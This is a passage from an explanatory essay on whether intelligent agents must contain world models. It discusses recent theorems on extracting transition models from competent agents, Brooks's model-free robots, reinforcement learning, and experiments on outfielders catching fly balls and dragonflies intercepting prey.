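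All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them. The algorithm still worked, apparently because the agents did well on average. The method may therefore be useful for other imperfect agents.

But the experiment can't show that intelligent agents need transition models, because the agents had them from the start. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training steps and used them to choose between the alternatives. The algorithm then roughly recovered those estimates from the choices alone. Testing the larger claim would require agents that had learned to reach many goals without any component designed to predict.

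### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.5, a robot could qualify by tossing a fair coin to choose between the buttons and then making its ten attempts. It would succeed exactly half the time for every k, and so at least half as often as the best possible robot, but we could learn nothing about the sill from its choices.

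The error bound is also looser for agents that randomise. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, it is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask the robot to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose it prefers seven failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row. If its choices are optimal, the probability of success must be between about 0.19 and 0.20.

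More surprisingly, the theorem extends to environments that the agent cannot fully observe, even ones where every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no skill at navigating. They have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. The agent needs intelligence only for its first decision, when it chooses the more likely alternative. It can reach a goal without finding out that it has done so.

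This makes the extension weaker evidence about intelligence. An agent that cannot tell one place from another has no practical way to learn the transition probabilities, so the theorem shows only what it would have to know if it were somehow competent. Cifuentes also points out that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes. When everything looks the same, an agent can achieve all such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about its surroundings. The result might also fail if the agent is penalized for taking a long time.

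### Is the model in the agent?

The delivery robot must contain information about the sill, because otherwise it could not choose correctly both in this building and in one with a lower sill, where the right choices are different. Under the information definition, the theorem therefore shows that a sufficiently general agent has a model, and that the model covers the consequences of the agent's actions. This is an advance on the good regulator theorem, which a constant response can satisfy.

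A system doesn't meet the stricter definitions of having a world model just because someone can infer facts about the world from it. A mountaineer can calculate the altitude from the temperature at which water boils, even though the pot contains no map of the mountain.

Suppose the delivery robot's maker works out the best action for every goal and every history and stores them in a huge table, like the one in Block's conversation machine. The robot only looks up what to do next. It makes the same choices as a robot that stores the number 0.7 and calculates from it, so the algorithm extracts the same estimate from both.

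As with Box 1 and Box 2, the difference shows up when someone changes what is stored. If an engineer changes 0.7 to 0.3 in the calculating robot, the robot switches buttons at k = 3 instead of k = 7, and its choices change for other goals that involve the sill. If the engineer changes one entry in the table, the table robot changes only its response to one goal in one situation. No part of the table stands for the sill. The calculating robot clearly uses a transition model, and the table robot apparently does not.

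Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that they have proved the existence of a model "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a similar warning about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which extracts a model of causes and effects from agents that can adapt to changes in their surroundings. That theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

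An agent with access to a world model may not use it, either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), language-model agents could consult a separate world model but rarely did. On agent tasks, most did worse on average with it, except for the GPT-5 family.

The extraction algorithm supplies the goals and converts a switch at k = 7 into a probability, but it contains no facts about any particular sill. The same algorithm works for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, and its only input is the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues contrast this with probes, which researchers have to train for a particular network and which may therefore contain part of the model themselves. This is a good answer to the worry that the information comes from the algorithm. However, the extracted model can run offline only on the observer's computer, so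 extracting it doesn't show that the agent has the information in a form it could use to predict anything.

The observer also cannot attribute whatever model is convenient to the agent. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they had particular beliefs and values. Richens and colleagues object that one may be able to attribute beliefs and values even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their algorithm has to produce probabilities close to the true ones, so the observer has much less freedom than in Virgo and colleagues' interpretation of the thermostat.

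The table robot is also an unrealistic way to build a general agent. In an environment as small as the experiment's, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Ten questions about each make 20,000 entries, which cover only a tiny fraction of the possible goals. A robot with less memory would need to store something more general. The shortest summary of the ten answers about the sill is "switch at seven", which is close to a record of the probability. To reuse it for twenty attempts, the robot would have to double it to fourteen, which is much like calculating from a probability of 0.7.

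This is a good reason to expect a compact and very general agent to contain something like a transition model. But the argument relies on the agent being compact, as Wentworth's argument relied on limited memory, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues has no condition on the agent's size.

The theorem is most useful as a result about learning. The table's maker knew the probabilities, but an agent that learns by itself has to get that information from experience. Any training method that makes an agent competent at long goals must also give it this information. Richens and colleagues infer that this removes a key motive for model-free methods. That seems too strong, since a designer might still find it easier to train a policy directly than to build and train a separate predictive component.

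### How competent real agents are

The definition of competence requires an agent to choose well between goals as well as pursue them skilfully. Imagine a delivery robot that drives as well as any robot could, but chooses between goals as if it got over the sill 90% of the time. At k = 8 it presses the right-hand button, because it estimates the probability of more than eight successes at 0.74. The true probability is 0.15, while the probability of eight or fewer is 0.85. The robot therefore does less than a fifth as well as the best possible robot, even though it drives equally well.

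To count as competent, an agent must already be good at judging how likely its actions are to work, so the proof's assumption is close to its conclusion. The argument is not circular, because the definition of competence refers only to success. Ordinary decisions can also require this kind of judgment, such as whether to attempt a repair or fetch an engineer. But an animal that moves skilfully through a forest has not shown that it could choose well between such goals.

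Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent falls short of optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone, then for any δ below 1, it does worse than δ allows at some sufficiently long goal. Small weaknesses compound, so an agent that performs one step 95% as well as possible will do less than half as well as possible at a goal that requires the step fourteen times. This is compatible with the result of Richens and colleagues, whose agents can also use their history and only need to be competent up to a fixed depth. But the bound that Richens and colleagues prove becomes tight only when the depth is large, where competence is hardest to maintain.

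Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time. If an agent has a failure rate δ below 0.5 on suitable goals about a particular transition, the error for that transition is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and n = 100, this is about 0.008, whereas the bound by Richens and colleagues gives 0.07. But the observer needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to check which transitions qualify, so the method can only confirm that an agent's choices fit a part of the world the observer already knows.

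To test this, Lu and colleagues put agents in a maze with 625 states. An agent fetched a key and opened a door by a nearly optimal route when the key and door were at transitions that had passed the check, but it often got stuck going in circles when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed it. These agents also planned with an explicit model, learned from random walks, so the experiment shows that such a model can be good in some places and poor in others.

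When an agent performs badly, its behaviour reveals little about the world. Lu and colleagues prove that it is then possible to construct a false model under which the same behaviour would be competent. For example, a robot that keeps driving into a locked door would be acting sensibly if such doors often gave way. An observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the robot has a false model or plans badly with an accurate one.

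Finally, the proofs apply only if an agent can always return to the same state and try again with the same chances. A robot that falls down the stairs or an animal caught by a predator may not get another attempt. An agent facing such risks may have good reason to predict what will happen before it acts, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

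## Robots and learning systems built with and without models

The proofs cover only agents and surroundings that meet their assumptions. Engineers can instead build a machine without a model and test what it can do. If the machine succeeds at a task, that task does not require a model, though other tasks might. A failure proves less, because a better design without a model might have succeeded.

When a machine said to have no model succeeds, that is not clear evidence that intelligence can do without one. Whether the machine lacks a model depends on how "model" is defined, and its designer may have solved much of the problem beforehand.

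### Robots that modelled first and acted afterwards

Brooks's *Intelligence Without Reason* describes three early mobile robots: Shakey (late 1960s), the CART at Stanford, and Hilare in Toulouse. Each sensed its surroundings and built a two- or three-dimensional model of them. A planner then worked out a path using only the model, and the robot tried to follow it. Brooks calls this approach "sense-model-plan-act", and Robot C uses it too.

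These robots were extremely slow, even though they used the most powerful computers available and worked in specially prepared surroundings that hardly ever changed. In some of Shakey's experiments a person secretly moved a block, but usually only about once in a run of many hours. The CART misjudged its position because shadows moved with the sun. Most of the computing time went to perception and building the model, and relatively little to planning and acting.

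Brooks concluded that complete internal models of the surroundings are impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. But few people would insist on a *complete* model, and Craik did not. The slowness was also partly due to the computers of the period, and it came mainly from scene reconstruction. Robot C's rule for how its layout changes would have needed almost no computation.

### Allen's three layers

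Brooks's alternative was the subsumption architecture, which builds a robot from layers of simple units. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, explains that each unit starts as a reflex in which sensor signals pass through a fixed logic circuit to an output, so the same input always gives the same response. Adding timers turns these reflexes into what Brooks called augmented finite state machines, which pass signals along wires but share no memory.

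Brooks's robot Allen had three layers. The lowest used sonar, which measures distance by echoes, to keep Allen from hitting things. It treated every echo as a force pushing the robot away. If the force falls with the square of the distance, a chair half a metre to the left pushes with a force of 1/0.5² = 4, and a wall one metre to the right pushes with a force of 1, so the robot moves right. The forces cancel halfway between two walls. The layer needs no record of what the objects are or where they were a moment ago. Robot A works in much the same way with two sensors.

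The second layer made Allen wander, and the third made it explore distant places. According to Müller, each layer becomes active only when the one below is not busy. A new layer can also change what the existing ones do by inhibiting a unit's output or suppressing its input. Suppose the third layer is steering towards a distant doorway on the left when the second signals a right turn. The third layer can suppress that signal, and Allen keeps heading for the doorway. If a person then steps in front of Allen, the lowest layer turns the robot away, and the third layer steers for the doorway again once the way is clear.

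No unit in Allen contains a plan to go round the person to reach the doorway, though someone watching would probably say that Allen did just that. Brooks calls this emergence, meaning that behaviour that looks goal-directed comes from simpler parts that have no such goal. Müller objects that at least the avoidance is not emergent, because the designers built it in. That is right about the lowest layer, but the route round the person is a better example of emergence, since it depends on where the person stands.

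### What Brooks rejected

Brooks summed up his approach as "the world is its own best model". A robot that can look at a chair again has less need to store the chair's position, and what it sees will be up to date. But the world cannot do everything that Craik wanted from a model. A robot at the top of a staircase can keep looking at the stairs, but if it relies on the world alone, it has to drive forward to find out what would happen.

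Brooks published his best-known paper on the subject, "Intelligence without representation", in 1991. Later that year, in *Intelligence Without Reason*, he complained that critics had misread it as rejecting all representation. According to *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he wrote that he had rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but added, "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world."

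Traditional schemes kept facts in a central store, with a symbol for each object. One of Brooks's examples is a formula stating that a person can sit on a chair. He argued that the researcher who writes such a formula has already done the difficult part, which is picking out a chair from everything else in view and deciding what matters about it. The program only has to search through the formulas.

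Müller thinks that Brooks's robots have about as much representation as traditional ones, and are distinctive because they lack a central controller. The states of Allen's circuits depend on its sensors, so they carry information about the room, and in the broadest sense Allen does have a model. But it is good evidence that a robot can move about competently without a central, detailed model.

Another robot from the same laboratory, Toto, did build a map. As it wandered, it produced a graph of points joined by links and tracked its position on it. Brooks presented Toto as proof that his architecture could handle maps even though it had no data structures or convenient central store.

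A map can work without a central store if each landmark has its own small unit. Suppose the units for a door, a corridor and a window are wired in a row, and the robot is at the door. When the robot needs to reach the window, the window's unit sends a signal through the corridor's unit to the door's unit, and the robot sets off in the direction the signal came from. No unit contains the whole route, but the links match connections in the building and the robot uses them to choose its way, so the network as a whole satisfies both the structural definition and the condition of use. If each link also records which move leads to which landmark, the network is a small transition model.

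Müller also describes a robot vacuum cleaner by Peter Wallis that combines reactive control, triggered when a sensor signal passes a preset limit, with a separate module that builds a grid map. Brooks was sceptical about one such combination, a traditional reasoning system on top of a reactive one. He thought it improved performance a little but only postponed the reasoning system's limitations.

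### A walker that climbs stairs it cannot detect

*Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT* (Kennaway, 1999) describes a simulated six-legged robot called Archy. PCT, or perceptual control theory, is the theory that organisms act to keep their perceptions near desired values. Archy has two main layers of feedback controllers. Six controllers control the body's height, forward and sideways position, heading, and tilt in two directions. Eighteen more control the joints, with three per leg.

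In Brooks's architecture a higher layer can override a lower one, but in Archy it only sets the lower layer's targets. When the body is too low, the height controller sets targets that make every leg swing down at the shoulder and open at the elbow. Several body controllers may send conflicting targets to the same joint, and each corrects for the others' effects as it would for a push from outside. The same kind of correction can keep Archy upright when a force presses down on it or when it loses some of its legs, as long as it has enough left to balance on.

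Walking relies on the same mechanism. The program lifts the front pair of feet, puts them down further forward, then does the same with the middle and back pairs. If each foot moves six centimetres, moving one pair shifts the average position of the six feet forward by two centimetres, which leaves the body two centimetres behind where its controller should keep it. The controller swings all the legs back, which moves the body forward. After all three pairs have stepped, the body has moved six centimetres.

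Archy also senses the direction and distance of a landmark, and turns or walks accordingly. When Kennaway put a short staircase between Archy and the landmark, the robot climbed up one side and down the other without detecting any stairs, and only had to lift its feet high enough.

In a later version, Kennaway used 44 proportional controllers, which follow the same kind of rule as the heater controller. This robot finds food by comparing the scent at its two antennae, and withstands a simulated wind that it cannot sense. It contains no information about the shape of the ground ahead or how many pieces of food there are. But people who see it go round the side of a hill to a piece of food tend to think that it planned the route, and when it heads for one piece instead of another, they tend to think that it made a choice.

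This is strong evidence against inferring plans from behaviour, but weaker evidence that walking needs no model of any kind. Kennaway wrote in 1999 that Archy had no model of its surroundings or itself. The later robot has a limited model of itself, because it calculates the positions of its feet from its joint angles and limb lengths. Both robots exist only in simulation, and Archy's simulation is simplified so that its feet rise and land instantly.

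Some of Archy's success on the stairs also came from Kennaway's understanding of them. At first, Archy measured its tilt relative to gravity and couldn't climb. Kennaway realised that a body of this shape has to lie roughly parallel to the staircase, and made the robot measure its tilt relative to its feet instead. Archy did not need to understand stairs to climb them, but it could not have made that change itself.

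Evolution could have done for animals what a designer does for a robot. In *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, Brooks describes evolution as a very long-term form of learning. He imitated it with a six-legged walking machine controlled by a series of networks, each of which only added to the one before.

### Kirsh's reply

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. His example is an insect that eats sugar and must avoid slow but wily predators. It could have separate units for feeding, wandering, stopping short and running away, each responding to something it can sense nearby. If the units override one another in the right order, the insect will seem to choose among several goals, although it never predicts the results of its actions. Kirsh says this design replaces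 representation with control.

He also thought this kind of control could go well beyond simple reflexes. People doing a jigsaw puzzle look for a particular edge or colour, and what they find determines what they look for next. If the pieces constrain one another enough, people may finish the puzzle without working out any moves in advance.

But Kirsh doubted Brooks's claim that almost all intelligent activity is like this. At the other end of the range are chess, mathematical problems and questions with no obvious answer. In between, people take advice, leave themselves reminders, prepare for things, and compare a new case with an old one. Kirsh thought these activities were neither rare nor necessarily slow. For example, a speaker chooses among dozens of words within a fraction of a second, and must use concepts to do so.

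Kirsh uses "concept" to mean the ability to recognise a property that different things share, and to consider whether something else might have it too. A creature with the concept *red* can apply it to apples and to paint, and can think about a red apple when none is in sight. Kirsh argues that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or are computationally simpler with them.

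Kirsh writes that many kinds of thinking depend on concepts but not on an articulated model of the world, so his reply is not quite an argument for world models. Someone following the advice "never leave a red tap open" needs the concept of red but doesn't need to be able to predict what the tap would do. His reply also leaves open whether concepts are necessary for a task or only make it simpler. If they only make it simpler, a sufficiently elaborate machine could still do the task without them.

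### A hidden goal, a delayed effect and a detour

Suppose a robot has to reach a charger that lies to the left or the right of a junction at the end of a corridor, and a lamp at the start of the corridor shows which side it is on. At the junction, the robot can see neither the lamp nor the charger. If the two cases are equally common and the robot always responds the same way to the same sensor readings, it will turn toward the charger only half the time. With one bit of memory to store what the lamp showed, it can turn the correct way every time.

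The robot can store the bit in its own position instead of internally, much as Brooks recommended. If it drives along the left wall when the lamp signals "left" and along the right wall when the lamp signals "right", it can later use its distance from the walls to decide which way to turn. Archy has no such rule. It turns right whenever its landmark is out of sight, so it might turn on the spot indefinitely if a wall hid the landmark.

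Delayed effects are harder for a robot to handle by reacting, because nothing may look wrong when it has to act. Suppose a delivery robot uses 1% of its battery for every two metres and recharges before an errand if the level is below 20%. At 30%, it sets off for a room 40 metres away. The round trip takes 40%, so it stops 20 metres short of home. A threshold of 40% would prevent this, but the robot would then also recharge unnecessarily before five-metre errands. Its designer could set a separate threshold for each room. A robot that can predict its battery use from the distance doesn't need these thresholds, and can handle a new room once it learns how far away it is.

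A robot can get around an obstacle without a model, though a model can make the detour shorter. Suppose a robot meets a 20-metre wall two metres from the wall's left end. If it always turns right and follows the wall, it gets past after 18 metres. With a map, it would turn left and get past after two. Without a model, the robot can't manage a detour on which a mistake would destroy it, for example because there is a flight of stairs to the right.

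None of these tasks strictly requires a transition model. The first needs memory, or something outside the robot that serves as memory, and the other two can be done with fixed rules. But the designer has to foresee each difficulty and write a rule for it. The philosopher Andy Clark predicted that internal representations would become more common as tasks deal more with things that are distant, abstract or non-existent. The three examples fit that prediction, at least where the designer cannot list the cases in advance.

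### Learning the rules instead of writing them

A robot can also learn its rules by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. It receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing, and tries to collect as much as possible. A model-free learner works directly from this experience, while a model-based learner also learns a transition model and uses it to choose actions.

Suppose four rooms stand in a row and there is a charger in room 4. A robot can move one room left or right, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger. A common model-free method, Q-learning, stores a value Q for each action in each room. In its simplest form, the robot replaces a value after each move with

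Q(room, action) = reward + 0.9 × the highest Q in the next room.

The factor 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. All the values start at zero. On its first trip from room 1 to room 4, the robot changes only the value of moving right from room 3, which becomes 1, because the earlier moves brought no reward and led to rooms whose values were still zero. The second trip raises the value for room 2 to 0.9, and the third raises the value for room 1 to 0.81. In a row that takes 20 moves to cross, the robot would need 20 trips to raise the value for the first room above zero.

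A model-based robot can store the three transitions during its first trip. It can then work backwards from the charger and calculate all three values without moving again. So it needs one trip instead of three.

But this comparison is a little unfair to model-free learning. If the Q-learning robot keeps a list of its three moves, it can repeat the calculation for each move in reverse order and get the same values after one trip. Engineers call this experience replay. The list records what followed each move, so some people would call it a crude transition model. Unlike a more general model, it contains nothing about moves the robot has never tried.

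The two methods differ more when the goal changes. If someone moves the charger to room 1, the model-based robot's record of how the rooms connect is still correct, so the robot only has to plan again. The Q-learning robot's stored values still lead it to room 4, so it has to learn new ones.

A model-free policy can avoid this problem by taking the goal as an input. Zhu defines policies this way, and points out that an agent's history can also help it identify unfamiliar surroundings. However, the agent then has more to learn. With 100 rooms and two moves in each, a transition model has 200 entries, while a table of values for every room, move and goal has 100 × 2 × 100 = 20,000. A neural network can find patterns that make many of these entries unnecessary, so the real difference may be much smaller.

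### Learning from imagined experience

Zhu distinguishes two ways to use a learned world model. An agent can plan with it just before acting, as Robot C does, or practise in it, using simulated experience to improve its policy. Simulated practice is attractive for robots because trial and error in the real world takes a lot of time and work. A real kitchen, for example, has to be tidied after a mistake before the robot can try again, while a simulation can restart from the same position.

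Imagined experience helps a robot make better use of real experience, but it doesn't add facts about the world. Suppose a robot tries to get over a door sill 100 times and succeeds 70 times. It estimates its chance of success at 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.05. It can now imagine 10,000 attempts and use them to plan the best route across several sills, but its estimate for the sill won't become more accurate, because it still rests on 100 real attempts.

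Errors also accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, its probability of predicting 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Planning can make this worse, because a planner looks for the best predicted result. If the model wrongly includes a gap in a wall, the planner will tend to choose routes through it because they seem shorter. Robots can limit the damage by planning only a few steps ahead, then replanning from new sensor readings.

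Once an agent has practised in a model, an engineer may be able to delete the model and keep only the trained policy, which would behave as before. The policy would be good because it was trained in the model, much as a thermostat works because of its designer's understanding. So even if learning with a model were the only practical way to produce a capable robot, the finished robot might not contain that model as a separate part.

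### Where the two approaches meet

The distinction between policies and world models is less sharp in some recent systems. Zhu describes "world-action models", which learn to predict observations and actions together. The idea depends on the joint probability of an action and what follows it. This can be split in two ways:

p(action, outcome) = p(action) × p(outcome | action) = p(outcome) × p(action | outcome).

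All these probabilities also depend on what the agent has observed so far. The factor p(action) is a policy. The factor p(outcome | action) is a forward model, which gives the consequences of an action, and p(action | outcome) is an inverse model, which gives the action that probably led to an outcome. A single network trained on the joint distribution could in principle supply all of them.

They still give different results in use. Suppose a robot learns from recordings of people opening a stiff door. In 90% of the recordings the person pushes the door, which works half the time. In the other 10% the person presses the handle, which always works. A robot that imitates the recordings will push 90% of the time. If it uses the inverse model to infer what people did when the door opened, the most likely answer is still a push, with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. Only the forward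 model lets the robot directly compare a 50% chance of success with a 100% chance, and so choose the handle. A model-free learner could also discover the handle, but it would have to learn from success and failure instead of just copying people.

Current disagreement is therefore often about whether an agent needs a separate component for prediction. Richens and colleagues hold that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a transition model, but their proof allows that model to be implicit in the agent's policy. Zhu does not think an explicit model is always necessary, but holds that to act effectively, an agent often has to capture relevant parts of its surroundings and how they change. Müller, whose view is closer to Brooks's, considers Brooks's approach promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones, if people give up the assumption that intelligence needs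 central control.

Large language models show why the disagreement is hard to settle by looking at how a system is built. Their basic training is to predict the next piece of text, and no part of their design is a transition model of the physical world. But the text describes many actions and their consequences. Zhu points out that the same training can teach a network to choose an action, predict its result, or infer what someone must have done, depending on what comes before the text it has to predict. So the finding that most language-model agents did worse with a separate world model to consult doesn't show how much they could already predict without it.

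## Experiments on animals and people

An engineer can open a robot and look for a part that predicts. Psychologists and biologists have no design document for a rat or a baseball player, so they often have to rely on behaviour. Ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to whether a system uses a model, because Robots A, B and C might all cross an easy room in the same way. Experimenters can instead set up conditions in which a system that uses a model should behave differently from one that reacts to its present input.

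Experimenters can test whether a person or animal uses a model of the world by removing the input. If a ball vanishes in mid-air, a catcher can keep going only by predicting its path. Experimenters can also change the world halfway through a task. A person who relies on a prediction will briefly act as if nothing had changed, and the experimenter can infer from the mistake what the person expected. Another test is to offer an animal a route it has never taken and see whether it can tell where the route leads.

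### Catching a fly ball without predicting where it will land

A baseball outfielder may have three or four seconds to reach a ball hit high into the air. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman published a possible explanation of the catch that is simpler than the obvious one, in which the fielder works out the landing point from the start of the flight and runs there.

Let α be the angle of the ball above the fielder's eye level, so that

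tan α = height of the ball / horizontal distance to the ball.

If the fielder looked through an upright pane of glass, tan α would give the height of the ball's image on the glass. Chapman's rule is to run so that this image rises at a steady rate. The fielder should run back if the rise speeds up and forward if it slows down. Psychologists call this optical acceleration cancellation.

Suppose a ball stays up for four seconds, travels 15 metres per second horizontally and lands 60 metres from the bat. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 m/s², its height is 15, 20 and 15 metres after one, two and three seconds. The table gives tan α for fielders who stand still.

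| Distance from the bat | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | The image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m (the ball will pass overhead) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 | speeds up |
| 60 m (the landing point) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | rises steadily |
| 70 m (the ball will land in front) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 | slows down |

The fielder at 70 metres can make the image rise steadily by running forward at 2.5 metres per second, and will then reach the landing point when the ball does.

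The rule works because keeping tan α equal to ct, where t is the time since the hit and c is any constant, keeps the ball's height above eye level equal to ct times its distance from the fielder. When the ball comes down to eye level, its height is zero but ct is not, so the distance must be zero. This holds for any path, including one affected by wind and air resistance, provided that the fielder can run fast enough to keep the image rising steadily.

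The rule doesn't include a landing point or a value for gravity. Someone following it measures one quantity and corrects any departure from a target, as a car's cruise control does. This fits Gibson's view that a moving observer can get what it needs directly from the light. For balls that come down to one side, researchers have proposed additional rules, such as keeping the direction to the ball constant or running so that its image traces a straight line.

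### Changing the ball's flight, and changing gravity

On an ordinary fly ball, a fielder who predicts the ball's flight and one who follows Chapman's rule may run almost the same path. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, therefore altered a virtual ball's path in flight so that it broke the laws of physics. According to Brown University (2010), where they did the work, eight baseball players and four softball players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square while the researchers recorded how each player's head and glove moved.

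The players moved forward or back to cancel the optical acceleration. If they had calculated the landing point from the early flight, they would have headed for the place where a real ball would have come down. Their movements also fitted Chapman's rule better than the straight-line rule. William Warren concluded that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

This is good evidence against the idea that fielders make a single early prediction and then follow it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they keep revising a prediction, as a filter does, because a fielder who did that would also respond when the ball changed course.

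Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, built a model of this second kind of fielder. It estimates the remaining flight time from the ball's physical size s, the angle θ that the ball takes up in the fielder's view, the rate γ̇ at which the ball climbs in that view, and gravity g. At the start of the flight,

remaining time = 2sγ̇/(gθ).

Dividing s by θ gives the distance to the ball, and multiplying that distance by γ̇ gives the ball's upward speed. A ball that leaves at speed v takes 2v/g seconds to come back to the same height. Similar formulas give the landing point, and the fielder keeps updating both the time and the landing point.

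When gravity is normal, this model and Chapman's rule predict nearly identical paths, so the 2009 experiment could not distinguish between them. Aguado and López-Moliner therefore made gravity 10% stronger or weaker in some trials. Eleven people each ran after about 900 virtual footballs, which started 40 metres away and came down three metres from the runner's starting position. A person who expects normal gravity should overestimate the flight time when gravity is stronger. For example, if a ball stays up for 3.5 seconds in the stronger gravity, someone who relied entirely on normal gravity would expect it to stay up for 3.85 seconds.

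The runners' paths changed with gravity as the predictive model implied, while the optical rule implied a different pattern even with more adjustable parameters. The best fit gave normal gravity a weight of 0.19 and the simulated gravity a weight of 0.81, so the runners seem to have relied mostly on what they saw. In each trial the ball disappeared after 90% of its flight, and the runner pressed a button when they judged that it would have returned to eye level. For these judgments the weight of normal gravity rose to about a half, so the runners apparently relied more on stored information once they could no longer see the ball.

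This weakens the 2009 conclusion but doesn't reverse it. The runners moved only a few metres, the ball was out of sight for about a third of a second, and the predictive model fitted their running speeds only slightly better than the optical rule, accounting for about 98% of the variation against 94% to 96%. The predictive model is also very small. It puts a constant for gravity into a formula and doesn't simulate the ball's flight step by step. Aguado and López-Moliner acknowledge that the runners may have picked up the simulated gravity from a combination of optical quantities, without any stored representation of gravity.

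Chapman's rule also does not explain how fielders judge whether a ball is within reach. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that people do not use optical acceleration cancellation to make this judgment. A fielder might therefore follow the rule while running but use something else to decide whether to run.

### The rule as the best plan

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated catcher an explicit transition model of the ball and of its own running, then computed what it should do. The catcher estimates the ball's position and speed and keeps track of how uncertain that estimate is. At every step it plans the rest of the chase, takes the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. Its sight is sharp only near the centre of its view, and it runs more slowly backwards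 than forwards.

In one simulation the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about six metres from the landing point. The catcher kept its eyes on the ball and ran a curved path, as people do. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, and the catcher's movements also satisfied three other rules from the literature on human catching about as precisely as people's do, though nobody had programmed any of these rules.

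Belousov and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty. When a model's forecasts are unreliable, a long-range prediction is little better than a guess, and a catcher with enough time does best to keep watching the ball. A delay of 0.2 seconds hardly matters to an outfielder who has three seconds, but it matters a great deal to the player crouching behind the batter, who has only a fraction of a second.

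The rules failed when the ball flew over the simulated catcher's head too fast for it to keep up by running backwards. The best plan was then to turn away, sprint, and look for the ball again near the landing point. Willie Mays made a famous catch of this kind in the 1954 World Series, running to the fence with his back to the ball. Some researchers cite such catches as proof that fielders predict. Brown University points out that fielders rarely turn their backs and suggests that Mays may also have been lucky.

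A short look away proves little. The fielder who started at 70 metres ran to the ball at a constant 2.5 metres per second, and could have kept going with both eyes closed for a second. A turn followed by a sprint is harder to explain as continuing at the same speed, because the fielder changes speed while the ball is out of view.

After this result, the fact that fielders follow Chapman's rule is no longer evidence against their having a model, since an ideal planner with a model would follow it too. A fielder who uses only the rule and a planner who uses a model are like Box 1 and Box 2, which produced the same outputs from different parts. The result doesn't show that fielders have the planner's model, which was built into the simulated catcher. It does challenge explanations that use a separate rule for each situation. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, raises the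 question of how people would then decide when to switch rules. The simulated catcher doesn't have to decide this, because the same calculation produces both kinds of behaviour.

### Dragonflies and other hunters

Dragonflies catch other insects in flight, and *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* gives success rates of 83% to 97%. A dragonfly flies to where its prey is about to be rather than chasing it from behind, which looks like clear evidence of prediction.

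But a rule called proportional navigation can produce such a path. The hunter turns at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to the prey is changing. If the factor is three and that direction swings left by 10 degrees per second, the hunter turns left by 30 degrees per second. When the direction stops changing and the distance keeps shrinking, the two are on a collision course. The hunter reaches this course without estimating the prey's speed or the meeting point. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) found that the rule accounts for the flights of robber flies and killer flies (*Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*). Dragonfly paths fit it too, but they fit several other rules equally well, so the path alone doesn't show which rule a dragonfly uses.

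Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues tracked the position and orientation of a dragonfly's head and body together during chases, which last about half a second according to HHMI, the research institute where they worked. The dragonfly turns its head to keep the prey's image on the sharpest part of its eye. Leonardo reported in an earlier account of this research, *Guidance laws underlying prey capture in the dragonfly*, that the prey's position varied five to ten times less relative to the head than relative to the body.

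The argument that the dragonfly uses a model depends on the timing of its head movements. When its body turns, the prey's image slips across its eye unless its head turns the other way. If the body turned at 500 degrees per second and a visual reaction took 50 milliseconds, the image would slip 25 degrees before the head could respond. The head movements came too early to be reactions to the image slipping. Mischiati and colleagues concluded that the dragonfly predicts the effects of its own movements as well as the movement of its prey. According to the University of Maryland, it uses vision to respond to unexpected moves by the prey.

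A sceptic could explain the same timing by a fixed connection that also sends every steering command for the wings to the neck, with its sign reversed and its strength multiplied by a constant. The head would then counteract each turn as it happened, without anything in the dragonfly calculating a future state. To follow prey that moves steadily, the neck would need only one more signal, proportional to the prey's recent speed across the eye.

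This seems a fair description of what the dragonfly might contain, but it partly supports the opposing view. The connection works only if its strength matches how far the body turns for a given command. It therefore relates an action to its consequence, and because the dragonfly uses that relation, the connection is a small transition model of the dragonfly's own body. The flights give no evidence that the dragonfly can run this model offline.

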